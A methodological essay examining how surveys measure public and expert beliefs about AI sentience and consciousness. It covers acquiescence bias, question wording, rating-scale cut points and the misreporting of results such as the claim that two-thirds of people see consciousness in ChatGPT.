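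Few supporters of a ban seem to be thinking this way. In the 2021 data, caution about developing sentient AI was associated with seeing AI as a threat and unrelated to concern for the AI's welfare. In the 2023 supplement, the Sentience Institute found that 70% supported banning sentient AI, 71% AI-enhanced humans and 72% robot-human hybrids. Such similar results are unlikely if respondents weighed each technology separately. It's more likely that many answered from a general dislike of unsettling machines.

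The statements about respect and welfare in effect concern what people would owe an AI if it could suffer. Someone who is certain that no machine will ever feel anything can still agree that a sentient one would deserve respect. The answers therefore measure how much weight people give to suffering in any being, and are very weak evidence of how they regard ChatGPT. When the 2023 supplement asked about welfare standards for "robots/AIs" without the word "sentient", 43% were in favour. For sentient AIs, support was 59% in 2021 and 51% in 2026.

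Reporters can easily lose track of whether a survey item is about sentient AI. Gault wrote that 63% of people agreed that AI deserves respect and that 31% supported legal rights for AI, though both statements were about sentient AI. Gault also reported that 85% wanted "sentient AI" to be subservient to humans, though that item mentions only robots and AIs. Readers could wrongly conclude that the survey found most Americans want to respect their chatbots and keep conscious beings as servants.

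### Agreement that is hard to believe

Acquiescence could have inflated agreement with these statements, as Pauketat and colleagues note. In the 2023 supplement, the institute checked for this directly by asking about government regulation to slow AI down in two ways. It found 71% support when it asked about supporting the regulation and 37% opposition when it asked about opposing it. These figures add up to 108%, so if the pull towards agreeing was equally strong for both versions, it added 4 points to each, and true support was about 67%.

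Subtracting 4 points from the 2026 results would leave 65% for a ban on sentient AI, 60% for respect and 47% for welfare standards. Only welfare standards would lose majority support. But regulation is a familiar subject, and people may agree more readily with statements on which they have no view.

In 2021, the Sentience Institute found that 30% of Americans with an opinion agreed that the welfare of robots and AIs is "one of the most important social issues in the world today". This was before ChatGPT, and it is very hard to believe that so many people were seriously troubled by the welfare of robots. In March 2022, before the results came out, the institute asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict how people had answered this question and four others.

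| Question in the 2021 survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare is among the most important social issues (agree) | 4% | 30% |
| Legal rights for sentient AI (agree) | 15% | 37% |
| Global ban on developing sentient AI (agree) | 24% | 58% |
| AI may harm future generations (agree) | 66% | 69% |
| AI could ever be sentient (yes) | 39% | 35% |

The forecasters guessed too low on all four agree-disagree items and slightly too high on the only question that offered "yes", "no" and "not sure". Acquiescence would produce that pattern. So would a few dozen forecasters who didn't know public opinion very well, and some may not have realised that the institute would leave out people with no opinion. Including those people lowers the result for the ban to 48%, still twice the forecast. The forecasters did well on harm to future generations, a fear that most people had presumably met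 before, but missed by far more on the subjects that would have been new to respondents.

If almost all of the 30% would agree with anything vaguely kind, the false-yes rate on these items is above 25%. Assuming a rate of 25% and no errors in the opposite direction, the formula adjusts the 2026 results to 59% for a ban, 52% for respect and 35% for welfare standards. This assumption is harsh, since some people may have read the welfare statement as saying only that the subject matters, but even under it a majority supports a ban.

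The surrounding questions also matter. In the main 2023 survey, 62% of respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 70% in a supplement that used the same statement that year. The supplement focused on safety and the risk of human extinction, which may have made respondents more inclined to support a ban. The two surveys also questioned different people, but chance would seldom produce an 8-point gap between samples of more than 1,000. This gap within one year is nearly as large as the 11-point rise in support for a ban between 2021 and 2026.

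### The poll on banning slaughterhouses

An earlier Sentience Institute poll led to an argument about whether people who agree to a ban mean it. In October 2017, the institute and Ipsos asked 1,094 American adults 17 questions about food and farming, according to Animal Charity Evaluators. According to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, the institute reported that 47% of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses, 49% a ban on factory farming and 33% a ban on all animal farming. As in AIMS, these figures left out people without an opinion. When they are included, support for the slaughterhouse ban was 43%.

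By one estimate, only about 1% of Americans are vegetarians. In the institute's survey, 97% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose, so most respondents who wanted to close every slaughterhouse must also have agreed with that statement. The institute's co-founder nevertheless took the results as a sign that campaigners might succeed with stronger proposals.

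Two researchers at Oklahoma State University, Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray, thought the results "frankly, seemed outrageous". They repeated the question in 2018 and also found 47% in favour of banning slaughterhouses. They then asked those who had agreed whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock are killed for meat, and that without them there would be no meat to eat. About 27% said they had not. Excluding them left 34% in favour of a ban. Some of the others may have been too embarrassed to admit it, so 34% could still be too high. The institute ran its survey twice more and got 45% and 49%.

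By ordinary standards, the finding had replicated very well. Rethink Priorities argued that this was the wrong kind of replication, and that the same opinion needed to be measured in a different way. If people misunderstand a question, they will misunderstand it every time, so repeating it will only produce the same answers again.

In 2022 Rethink Priorities wrote a new question. Respondents read that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, and that these are places where workers kill farmed animals for meat. They also read a supporter's argument, that killing animals is wrong and no method is humane, and an opponent's, that people have a right to eat meat and that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable. They could support the policy, oppose it or say they didn't know. Half of the 700 people in a first survey also had to explain their answer, as did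 all 2,698 people in a second.

Norwood had run another experiment with Logan Britton, reported in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* (2022). About half of the respondents saw the institute's original statement, and the other half saw a version that added a promise to stop eating meat. The table counts everyone in each sample, including people without an opinion. The figures for Britton and Norwood come from a later tally of about 1,500 of their respondents.

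| Survey | Version | Support a ban on slaughterhouses |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2017 | Original statement | 43% |
| Britton and Norwood, 2019 data | Original statement | 26% |
| Britton and Norwood, 2019 data | "and will stop eating meat" added | 18% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Definition and arguments | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Definition, arguments and a request for reasons | 8% |
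| Rethink Priorities, August–September 2022 | Definition, arguments and a request for reasons | 16% |

The cause of the fall from 43% to 16% is unclear because Rethink Priorities used a different panel five years later, added a definition and two arguments, and changed the answer options. It did not give a random half of its respondents the original statement, so the effects of these changes can't be separated. The panel may have contributed. When the institute compared the two sources in 2024, support for banning sentient AI was 9 points lower on Prolific than in its main sample, with identical wording. It is also unclear whether asking for reasons lowers support. The margin of error runs from 4% to 14% for the 8% figure and from 11% to 35% for the 20% figure, and the larger survey's result fell between the two figures.

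Britton and Norwood's experiment is a better test because both versions went to people in the same survey. Adding the promise to stop eating meat lowered support by 8 points overall, and from 42% to 24% among people who had an opinion. The 42% is close to what the institute had always found, so much of the difference between 43% and 26% in the table comes from the 37% of Britton and Norwood's respondents who said they had no opinion. But the added words do more than clarify the question, because a person can sincerely want a law against something they would go on doing until it passed. Americans, for example, have voted to ban cages for laying hens while continuing to buy eggs from caged hens.

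The institute also has data that support its position. In 2021 it gave people one reason for and one reason against banning all animal farming, and asked them to place themselves on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.1, on the side of a ban, so presenting both sides does not automatically make support for a ban collapse. But the institute contrasted reducing harm to humans and animals with providing the meat that consumers are used to, while Rethink Priorities contrasted a claim that killing animals is wrong with a right to choose. The institute's arguments make a ban look better than Rethink Priorities' do, and a question that includes arguments partly measures how good they are.

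In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city limits. The vote is weaker support for the institute's figure than it appears, because the campaigners said they had nothing against slaughterhouses elsewhere and just didn't want one nearby.

The statement about sentient AI has the same form as the one about slaughterhouses. It begins "I support a global ban on" and does not mention what anyone would give up. Most people don't know what such a ban would forbid, or whether it would stop companies from releasing a more capable chatbot. If the statement said that it might, support could well fall below 69%, as it fell for slaughterhouses when meat was mentioned. The slaughterhouse answers were clearly suspect because the people who agreed to the ban were eating meat, but there is no similar behaviour to compare with people's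 answers about sentient AI. Their support could also be more genuine, since a ban on something that doesn't exist would require ordinary people to give up little.

### Why the trends are more trustworthy

The institute's best defence is that it has asked the same questions for five years. It registered its methods and predictions before collecting the first data, and it publishes its data and code. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, although it can't correct a misleading question. The institute has also been open about its wrong predictions. For the 2021 wave, its researchers predicted a range for each result that they thought was 80% likely to contain it, but only 53 of the 77 results fell inside their ranges.

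The institute has also been cautious about claiming that opinion has changed. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 measures across the first two waves and reported only nine statistically significant differences. Their only wording change was to how people enter a number of years. In 2021, respondents typed 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was, and in 2023 the institute swapped the codes. Anyone who had typed 0 in 2021 to mean "now" would have dropped out of the average. This is a reason to be careful with the fall in the median forecast from 10 years to 5, but it doesn't affect the agree-disagree items.

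Holding the wording constant matters because a constant bias can't create a trend. If the error rates are the same in two years, subtracting one year's equation from the other's gives

change in observed share = change in true share × (1 − false-no rate − false-yes rate)

The errors make a real change look smaller. With both error rates at 10%, the observed fall of 11 points in the share who think sentient AIs deserve respect would correspond to a true fall of about 14 points. Errors at these fixed rates would not produce an observed fall if the true share had stayed the same.

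The error rates may not have been constant. The mix of panels behind an Ipsos sample can change from year to year, and so can the number of people who rush through the survey to get paid. But a rise or fall in acquiescence would push all the agree-disagree items in the same direction. Between 2021 and 2026, agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell by 11 points while support for banning their development rose by 11, so the two shares added up to 133% in both years. Careless answering is very unlikely to make people agree less with kind statements about AI and more with hostile ones, so opinion has almost certainly changed.

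Opinion has moved, but respondents may not have been judging the same thing each year. In 2021, "sentient robots/AIs" probably brought a film character to mind, while in 2026 it may have suggested a chatbot that could take their job. People could therefore answer differently without changing their principles about beings that suffer. When the Sentience Institute announced the 2026 results, Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, suggested that people resist extending moral concern to sentient AIs because they respond to them "as if they were already here".

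Leaving out people with no opinion could also have exaggerated the change. Suppose that out of 100 people in 2021, 62 agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, 21 disagreed and 17 had no opinion. The institute would report 75% agreement (62 out of 83). If 14 of the 17 had decided by 2026 that they disagreed, it would report 64% (62 out of 97), even though nobody who used to agree had changed their mind. Such a large drop in "no opinion" is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the 11-point fall. Publishing the share of all respondents who chose each answer, including "no opinion", would show how much.

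## The finding that two-thirds of people see some consciousness in ChatGPT

The Sentience Institute asks whether any existing AI is sentient and lets people answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, used a 100-point scale, and far more people seemed to attribute a mind to AI. They surveyed 300 US residents in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out, and reported that two-thirds thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness.

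Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and then rated its capacity for phenomenal consciousness, the philosophers' term for subjective experience, which means there is something it is like to be the system. The scale ran from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"), according to Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), who used the same measure a year later in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*.

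In 2023, 33% of respondents chose 1. The 67% who are said to see some consciousness in ChatGPT are everyone who chose a number from 2 to 100. Someone who thought ChatGPT was almost certainly an unfeeling machine, but wouldn't say "clearly", counts the same as someone who was sure it was conscious.

Colombatto and Fleming were fairly careful about this in their abstract, which says most people attributed "some possibility" of consciousness to such systems. Others were less careful. Live Science's headline, "Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'", turned a possibility into a belief, and the article's first sentence added that people think the models have these experiences "just like humans". *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a paper on animal minds, cites the survey as evidence that chatbots elicit "high attributions of consciousness". Even Colombatto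 said in a University of Waterloo press release that for most of the public AI consciousness is "already a reality".

The average rating in 2023 was 25.56, which means that fewer than half of participants leaned towards thinking ChatGPT conscious. If half had rated it above the middle of the scale, at 51 or more, and the other half had all rated it 1, the average would have been at least 26. The two-thirds who chose something other than 1 gave an average rating of about 38, which is still on the "does not" side.

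### The same answers with different cut points

The share of people who "see consciousness" in an AI depends on the cut point, the lowest rating that counts as seeing it. Colombatto and colleagues surveyed 410 Americans in July and August 2024, and the published figures allow a rough calculation of this share at three cut points.

| Ratings counted as seeing consciousness in ChatGPT | Share of participants |
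|---|---|
| 2 or more | 57% |
| 7 or more | At most 50% |
| 51 or more | Between about 4% and 35% |

The median rating for ChatGPT was 6 out of 100. The range in the last row is wide because it is based only on the share who chose 1 and the mean, median and standard deviation. Even the top of the range is well short of a majority. Both surveys' data are public, so readers can calculate the exact share.

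*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports every answer from a smaller survey in South Korea. The survey asked 123 people to rate how likely it was that Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness, on a scale from 1 ("completely unlikely") to 5.

| Lowest rating counted | Share of participants |
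|---|---|
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 5 | 15% |

Kang and colleagues emphasise the 91% and conclude that a majority "believe in the possibility" of AI having subjective experience. If 3 is the midpoint, they could have used the same answers to report that fewer than half thought it more likely than not. They could also have reported that about one in seven gave the highest rating. Moving the cut point changes the result by 76 percentage points, far more than the 21-point difference between the "forbid" and "not allow" wordings.

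The right cut point depends on the question. To measure how many people have ruled out machine consciousness, researchers should count those at the bottom of the scale, and the 67% figure is a reasonably good measure of how many have not ruled it out. Measuring how many people believe that ChatGPT is conscious requires a cut point somewhere above the middle. It is a mistake to use the first cut point and report the result as the share of people who believe ChatGPT is conscious.

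### Surveys since 2023

The share above the lowest point has varied a good deal between surveys.

| Survey | System rated | Participants | Above the lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | ChatGPT | 300 | 67% |
| United States, 2024 | ChatGPT | 410 | 57% |
| Poland | ChatGPT | 1,736 | 74% |
| South Korea | Claude 3 Opus | 123 | 91% |

The Polish paper, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, describes its 74% as closely mirroring the American result. That description fits the 2023 American figure, but 74% is 17 points above the 2024 one.

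The fall from 67% to 57% in the United States is probably too large to be chance. The average rating fell much less, from 25.56 to 21.51, and that difference is about as large as chance could produce in samples of this size. Among people who chose a rating above 1, the average hardly changed, at about 38 in 2023 and 37 in 2024. So nearly all of the change came from more people choosing the lowest rating. Reporting only the share above 1 makes a small shift in opinion look like a large one.

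Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples contained different kinds of people. The 2024 questionnaire also added a quiz in which ChatGPT supposedly gave people advice about the populations of countries. A random half of the participants took the quiz before rating ChatGPT, and their average rating was 24.2, compared with 18.7 for those who rated it first. The evidence for this effect is weak, since it only just passed the usual test of statistical significance and a second analysis found no real support for it. But the gap is larger than the fall in the average between the two years, so what people do just before rating an AI may affect their ratings as much as a year of news about it.

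The South Korean participants had a much stronger reminder of what a chatbot can do. Before giving their overall rating, they read 99 passages by Claude and rated how conscious Claude seemed in each. The researchers had picked the passages as key parts of 39 conversations, and in some of them Claude reflected on itself or expressed emotions. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers made people attribute more of a mind to it. After 99 passages, it isn't surprising that only 11 people called consciousness completely unlikely. Most of the participants were also under 50 and had a university degree, so the 91% is weak evidence about South Koreans in general.

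### Why so few say "yes"

When the Sentience Institute asked about ChatGPT by name in 2023, fewer than one in five people called it sentient. This is compatible with the two-thirds finding, because someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that ChatGPT is conscious should answer "no" or "not sure" to a yes-or-no question but choose a low number above 1 on the scale.

The number of people who say "no" is therefore a better comparison. In 2024, both research teams recruited Americans from Prolific. In the Sentience Institute's sample, 64% said that no existing AI was sentient, but only 43% of Colombatto and colleagues' sample gave ChatGPT the lowest rating. Anyone who is certain that no AI is sentient must also be certain that ChatGPT isn't. So if the two samples held the same opinions and everyone who said "no" was certain, at least 64% should have chosen the lowest rating. About a fifth of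 people seem willing to say "no" without being certain enough to choose the lowest rating, "clearly not".

Some of this fifth probably have real doubts. This is the best argument for using a scale, which records doubts that a yes-or-no question hides and a "not sure" option only partly captures. The doubts can matter because a person who sees a small chance that a chatbot can suffer may want companies to take precautions that a person who sees no chance would think absurd.

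Others may dislike choosing extremes. On a hundred-point scale, someone who is practically certain can choose 2 or 5 to avoid the end. Researchers could easily measure how common this is by asking the same people to rate a pocket calculator. If a fifth of them gave the calculator more than 1, their ratings of ChatGPT would need a similar downward adjustment.

Careless answers also affect the two formats differently. Someone who clicks at random on a hundred-point scale will count as seeing some consciousness in ChatGPT 99 times out of 100, because any answer above the lowest point counts. With three options, the same person would say "yes" only a third of the time. In 2024, 82 of the 500 participants failed too many attention checks. Colombatto and colleagues excluded them, so they can't have inflated the 57%, but a survey with weaker checks could easily report a majority that depended on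 such participants.

A scale also leaves it unclear what the numbers mean. A rating of 30 could mean a 30% chance that ChatGPT is fully conscious, or certainty that it is slightly conscious, as some people believe insects are. The word "clearly" in the labels suggests that the ratings measure confidence, and Live Science explained the scale that way. But Colombatto and Fleming also wrote that two-thirds of people thought ChatGPT had "varying degrees of phenomenal consciousness", which treats the ratings as amounts. Participants probably interpreted the scale in different ways too. A survey could remove the ambiguity by asking separately how likely ChatGPT is to have any experience and how much experience it would have.

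### Feeling and thinking

People may also have understood "conscious" in different ways. According to Live Science, the researchers accept that non-experts don't understand phenomenal consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. In everyday English, "conscious" can mean awake, aware of what is going on, or acting deliberately. A chatbot that keeps track of a long conversation might seem conscious in some of these senses to someone who is sure it feels nothing.

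Psychologists have found that people separate feeling from thinking when they judge other minds. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of various characters, including animals and babies. The answers fell along two dimensions: experience, the capacity for sensations and emotions, and agency, the capacity for reasoning and planning. People saw babies, for example, as having plenty of experience but little agency.

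In their 2024 survey, Colombatto and colleagues asked people to rate ChatGPT's capacity for ten mental states to do with experience, such as fear and happiness, and ten to do with intelligence, such as memory and planning. The average rating was 12 out of 100 for experience and 59 for intelligence. Participants who gave high numbers to everything couldn't have produced that 47-point gap, so most people evidently thought about what the words meant.

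The average consciousness rating, 21.5, falls between those two figures. It was strongly related to how much experience people attributed to ChatGPT, and less strongly to how much intelligence. This supports the researchers' view that most participants understood the question to be mainly about feeling, but it also suggests that some took intelligence into account. Colombatto and colleagues themselves say that judgements of consciousness blend the two. A survey about whether ChatGPT has emotions would therefore probably get lower numbers than one about whether it is conscious, even from people with the same opinion of ChatGPT.

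In the South Korean study, Kang and colleagues had three researchers score each passage on eight features, then checked which features went with higher ratings of consciousness for each participant. For 82 of the 123 participants, the features predicted the ratings better than chance. Participants generally gave higher ratings to passages that showed self-reflection or emotion and lower ratings to passages full of knowledge, perhaps because the facts reminded them of a search engine.

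More importantly for survey design, the participants used different criteria. Kang and colleagues sorted the 82 people into seven groups, including one that responded mainly to emotion, one to self-reflection and one to surprising ideas. Seven groups is a lot for 82 people, and another sample might divide differently. But the participants disagreed about what would count as a sign of subjective consciousness even though they had all read the same brief explanation of it. The eight features did not detectably explain the answers of the remaining 41 people, who may have been looking for something else or answering more or less at random.

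Respondents' comments suggest that people also differ in how they judge consciousness. One of the Sentience Institute's respondents in 2026 described AI tools as "non-living tools" that cannot experience feelings. Someone who reasons this way has ruled out every machine in advance, so no conversation with a chatbot should change their rating, while someone who judges by behaviour might raise theirs with each new model.

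*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked about the words themselves. It showed people the term "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency" and asked which capacities it requires. This can reveal that people understand a term differently from the researchers, but not how much that affects their answers about a real chatbot. Measuring the effect would require a split-ballot experiment that changed only the word. Without one, nobody can say how much of the difference between the yes-or-no polls and the hundred-point scale comes from the word "sentient" and how much from the answer format.

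### Chatbot users and companion apps

Colombatto and Fleming found that people attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT if they used it more often. Live Science took this to mean that the more people use such tools, the more likely they are to think them conscious. But it could also be that people who see a mind in ChatGPT enjoy talking to it more, and so use it more often.

The 2024 survey asked about the use of three kinds of AI. Colombatto and colleagues found no clear link between how conscious people thought ChatGPT was and how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT or voice assistants such as Siri. The ratings were linked to the use of social AI, apps such as Replika and Character AI that people talk to for company. Someone who used these apps daily would typically rate ChatGPT about 27 points higher than someone who never did, if their use of the other two kinds was the same. This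 is a big difference, since half of the participants gave ratings of 6 or less. The apps may have changed how people saw AI, or people inclined to see minds in machines may have been drawn to the apps.

In South Korea, by contrast, using chatbots and knowing how they work both correlated with higher ratings (0.31 and 0.34), which suggests that knowledge does not always make people sceptical. In Poland, more educated people were slightly more sceptical, but general education is not the same as knowing about language models.

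Chatbots and companions have since become harder to tell apart. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, screened about 4,000 American adults in May 2026 and found that 27% used AI for emotional or social purposes, as did 66% of those who used chatbots every day. Many of these people presumably use the same program to write emails and to talk about a divorce, so a survey that asks only how often people use chatbots will mix two kinds of use that may have different effects.

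Rainie and Husser then questioned 1,000 of the people who used AI for emotional support, and 43% felt that AI understood them as a person. If two-thirds of the general public really believed that ChatGPT had an inner life, one might expect a higher figure in this group. But "understands" could refer to intelligence as much as to feeling, and the survey used an agree-disagree item, so acquiescence may have raised the figure.

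AI use has grown across the population, but people have not become steadily more willing to see feelings in AI. When the ratings in the Sentience Institute's surveys fell back after 2023, people also felt less socially connected to AI. This fits the 2024 American result, in which treating AI as a companion mattered more than using it.

*AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review, reports that people are increasingly ready to attribute consciousness to current technology but still attribute much less sentience to AI than to biological life. A rating of 25 for ChatGPT would be easier to interpret if the same people had also rated a dog and an ant.

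### Saying it and believing it

Even a high rating may not reflect a belief that ChatGPT is conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that studies of this kind assume that people believe what they report, though they may not. The paper also separates direct attributions, such as "ChatGPT is conscious", from indirect ones, such as "it cares". A person might say "it cares" out of habit but, if asked directly, deny that ChatGPT is conscious.

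Colombatto and Fleming argue that the ratings are more than noise, because people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also attributed to it more of the mental states that usually go with consciousness. This is good evidence that people answered consistently. But someone who was playing along with the idea of a conscious chatbot would also say it had emotions, so the consistency doesn't show whether respondents believed their answers.

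In the 2024 quiz, participants could change their answers after seeing what they believed were ChatGPT's. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, but they were no more likely to follow it. Colombatto and colleagues found that perceived intelligence predicted whether people followed the advice.

This doesn't show that the ratings were insincere. A being with feelings need not know whether Colombia has more people than Germany, and a person who thought ChatGPT had moods might sensibly trust it less. A better test would give people a choice that depends on whether the chatbot can feel, such as giving up part of their payment to stop another participant from insulting it for an hour. People who rated it at 2 would probably keep the money, so the choices of people who rated it at 60 would be more interesting.

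## Surveys that ask experts about conscious AI

If people disagree about what "conscious" means, or have never thought about whether a machine could be conscious, researchers can give everyone a definition or survey people who know something about AI or consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, does both. In May 2024 the team asked the same questions of 582 AI researchers who had published in leading venues and 825 US adults on Prolific.

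### A definition partway through the survey

People in the public sample first had to pass an attention check by selecting 2021 instead of the current year, and the survey ended for the 12 who didn't. Everyone in both groups then got one word at random ("consciousness", "sentience" or "agency") and ticked which of eight capacities it requires. Next, they chose the earliest year in which an AI system would more likely than not have each capacity.

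Respondents only then read the definition that applied to the rest of the survey. It described subjective experience as the ability to experience the world "from a single point of ...", with examples of perceiving (such as seeing and hearing) and feeling (such as pleasure and pain). It also included the philosophers' idea that there is "something it is like" to be such a system. Respondents could reread the definition at any time by hovering over the term. The remaining questions came in four randomly ordered blocks, covering forecasts, how anyone could tell whether a system has subjective experience, moral status and regulation.

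The ticking exercise showed why a definition was necessary. Philosophers usually equate consciousness with subjective experience, but only 53% of the AI researchers thought consciousness required it, and 55% thought sentience did. Among the public, 49% thought sentience required it, while more than half thought sentience required free will and intelligence. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that respondents may understand the words differently from philosophers, may have found the short descriptions of the capacities unclear, or may not have read them carefully. If the last explanation is right, some respondents probably didn't read the longer definition carefully either.

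### What the definition leaves open

Two people can accept the same definition of subjective experience and expect the same technology, but still disagree about whether an AI would have it, because one thinks the right program would be enough and the other thinks only living things can feel. Dreksler and colleagues found signs of such differences when they asked what an AI would need in order to match a skilled human. Among the public, 68% thought it would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, compared with 43% of AI researchers. Someone in the 68% who expects good AI therapists by 2034 should also expect AI with subjective experience by then, but someone who thinks therapy doesn't require it can expect the same therapists without drawing that conclusion.

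The examples in a definition can also pull answers up or down. Before reading the definition, 41% of the researchers and 25% of the public had said that AI was already more likely than not capable of perceiving and being aware of the world. Mentioning seeing and hearing may make respondents think of a system with a camera and so pull their answers up. Mentioning pain may pull answers down, since 47% of the public had said that AI would never have positive or negative experiences such as happiness and suffering, and 52% that it would never have emotions.

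The researchers' answers to a later set of questions fit this. Two-thirds thought that "suffering sentient AI systems" could someday exist, and the median estimate of the chance of one existing by 2100 was 40%, compared with 70% for AI with subjective experience. The lower figure isn't necessarily a framing effect, because an AI might see colours without being able to suffer. But the definition of subjective experience had also mentioned pain, and a journalist could easily describe either figure as the chance that AI will "feel".

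Earlier questions may have affected the forecasts too. Everyone had already chosen a year for each capacity, including subjective experience, from a list of 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". A person who had picked 2034 would look inconsistent if they later put the chance by 2034 below 50%. When people could type any year for a 50% chance of subjective experience, the median was 2050 in both groups, which none of the four options fits. Randomising the order of the later blocks could not remove any effect of the list, because the list always came first.

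### The forecasts and the missing "never"

A random half of each group estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist in three given years.

| Year | AI researchers: median (middle half) | US public: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% (0–10%) | 5% (0–25%) |
| 2034 | 25% (5–60%) | 30% (6.5–60%) |
| 2100 | 70% (30–95%) | 60% (24–95%) |

The difference between the two groups is small compared with the differences within them. For 2100, a quarter of the researchers gave a probability of 30% or less and another quarter gave 95% or more. Even for 2024, the mean among researchers was 12%, because a minority thought it quite likely that such a system already existed.

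The other half of each group gave the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians were 2030, 2050 and 2100 for researchers, and 2030, 2050 and 2075 for the public. These respondents could not answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the dates earlier. They also excluded answers of 9999 or later, which some people may have typed to mean "never".

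The survey then asked all respondents how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would *never* exist. The median answer was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. Anyone who gives "never" a 25% chance cannot consistently name a year by which the chance of existence reaches 90%, since it can't rise above 75%. Yet the public's median year for 90% was 2075. If the two halves of the public sample held similar opinions, most of those who typed a year for 90% could not have given any year consistent with their answer about "never".

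Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two formats in the date of a 50% chance. But the curves differ at earlier and later dates, which a test of the midpoint can't detect because they cross there. The surveyed researchers' median chance for 2025 is 4.6% if they gave percentages and 0.1% if they gave years. For 2050 the medians are almost equal, at 49% and 50%, and for 2100 they are 71% and 90%. The 0.1% is not very reliable, because people who gave years said nothing about chances below 10%, so it is extrapolated from their other answers. Still, the two formats give different results for whether experts think conscious AI exists now.

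None of the forecast questions offered a "don't know" option. Respondents rated their confidence, and the median rating was about halfway up the scale for both researchers and the public. Few people chose "I don't know" on the questions that did offer it. For example, 7% of researchers and 9% of the public chose it when asked whether an AI would need subjective experience to write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition.

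### Philosophers and consciousness scientists

Surveys of philosophers and consciousness scientists have asked for opinions rather than probabilities. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which professional philosophers answered up to 100 questions. One was "For which groups are some members conscious?", and the groups included current and future AI systems. Respondents could accept a view, lean towards it, or choose from several other answers, such as that there is no fact of the matter. These other answers suit people who have thought about a question and reject its terms, but the published share for a view combines respondents who accept it with those who only lean towards it.

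Only 3% of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 accepted or leaned towards the view that some current AI systems were conscious, and 39% said the same of future ones. In a summary of the results, *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), the blogger SelfAwarePatterns wonders about the 5% who did not say that adult humans are conscious. Presumably few of them doubted it, and most objected to the question in some way. On the same question, 2% accepted or leaned towards the view that particles are conscious, so the 3% for current AI may include a few philosophers who think that nearly everything is. "Current" meant the systems of 2020, before ChatGPT, so the 3% is not an estimate of what philosophers think about today's AI.

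Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022), in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, surveyed 166 consciousness researchers who had attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019. When asked whether machines could have consciousness, 67% answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", far more than the philosophers' 39%. The two groups gave very similar answers about babies and animals.

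| Said to be conscious | Philosophers, 2020 | Consciousness researchers, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn or other babies | 84% | 80% |
| Fish | 65% | 62% |
| Worms | 24% | 26% |
| Future AI systems / machines | 39% | 67% |

The wording is a more likely explanation for much of the 28-point gap than a difference in views between consciousness researchers and philosophers. A philosopher who thinks a conscious machine is possible but will never be built should say yes to "could" and no when asked whether any future AI systems *are* conscious. Consciousness researchers did not give higher figures for fish, as they should have if they were readier to see consciousness everywhere. They may be less inclined to think that consciousness has to be biological or beyond science, but 67.5% of them thought that a full account of the brain's functions and behaviour would still leave something out, close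 to the 62% of philosophers who thought that consciousness poses a "hard problem" of this kind.

The experts did not agree on what "consciousness" means. Francken and colleagues told respondents to consider the content of consciousness, meaning what a person is conscious of, but did not define finer distinctions because the terms are common in the field. Respondents disagreed about some of these distinctions. For example, 61% thought that people experience more than they can access in thought or report, so respondents differed on what researchers are trying to explain. At least 45% of respondents found each of four theories promising, and those theories imply different requirements for a conscious machine. The 67% who answered yes on machine consciousness may therefore have had quite different machines in mind.

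### Possible, eventual and present

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked the same 67 specialists about digital minds in principle, in the future and in the present. This makes it easy to see how much the answers depend on which of the three a question is about. They defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, which includes simulated brains as well as AI. They also told respondents to count only minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

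| Claim about digital minds | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Possible in principle | 90% |
| Created at some point | 73% |
| Created by 2100 | 65% |
| Created by 2050 | 50% |
| Created by 2030 | 20% |
| Created by 2025 | 4.5% |

These answers are consistent with one another, and none of the differences is a framing effect. But a headline that "experts say AI can be conscious" could be based on the 90% figure, and many readers would assume it was about the chatbot on their phone, for which the relevant figure is at most 4.5%. The surveys also set different thresholds, so an AI with the inner life of a mouse would not count as a digital mind in this survey but would count as having subjective experience in Dreksler's.

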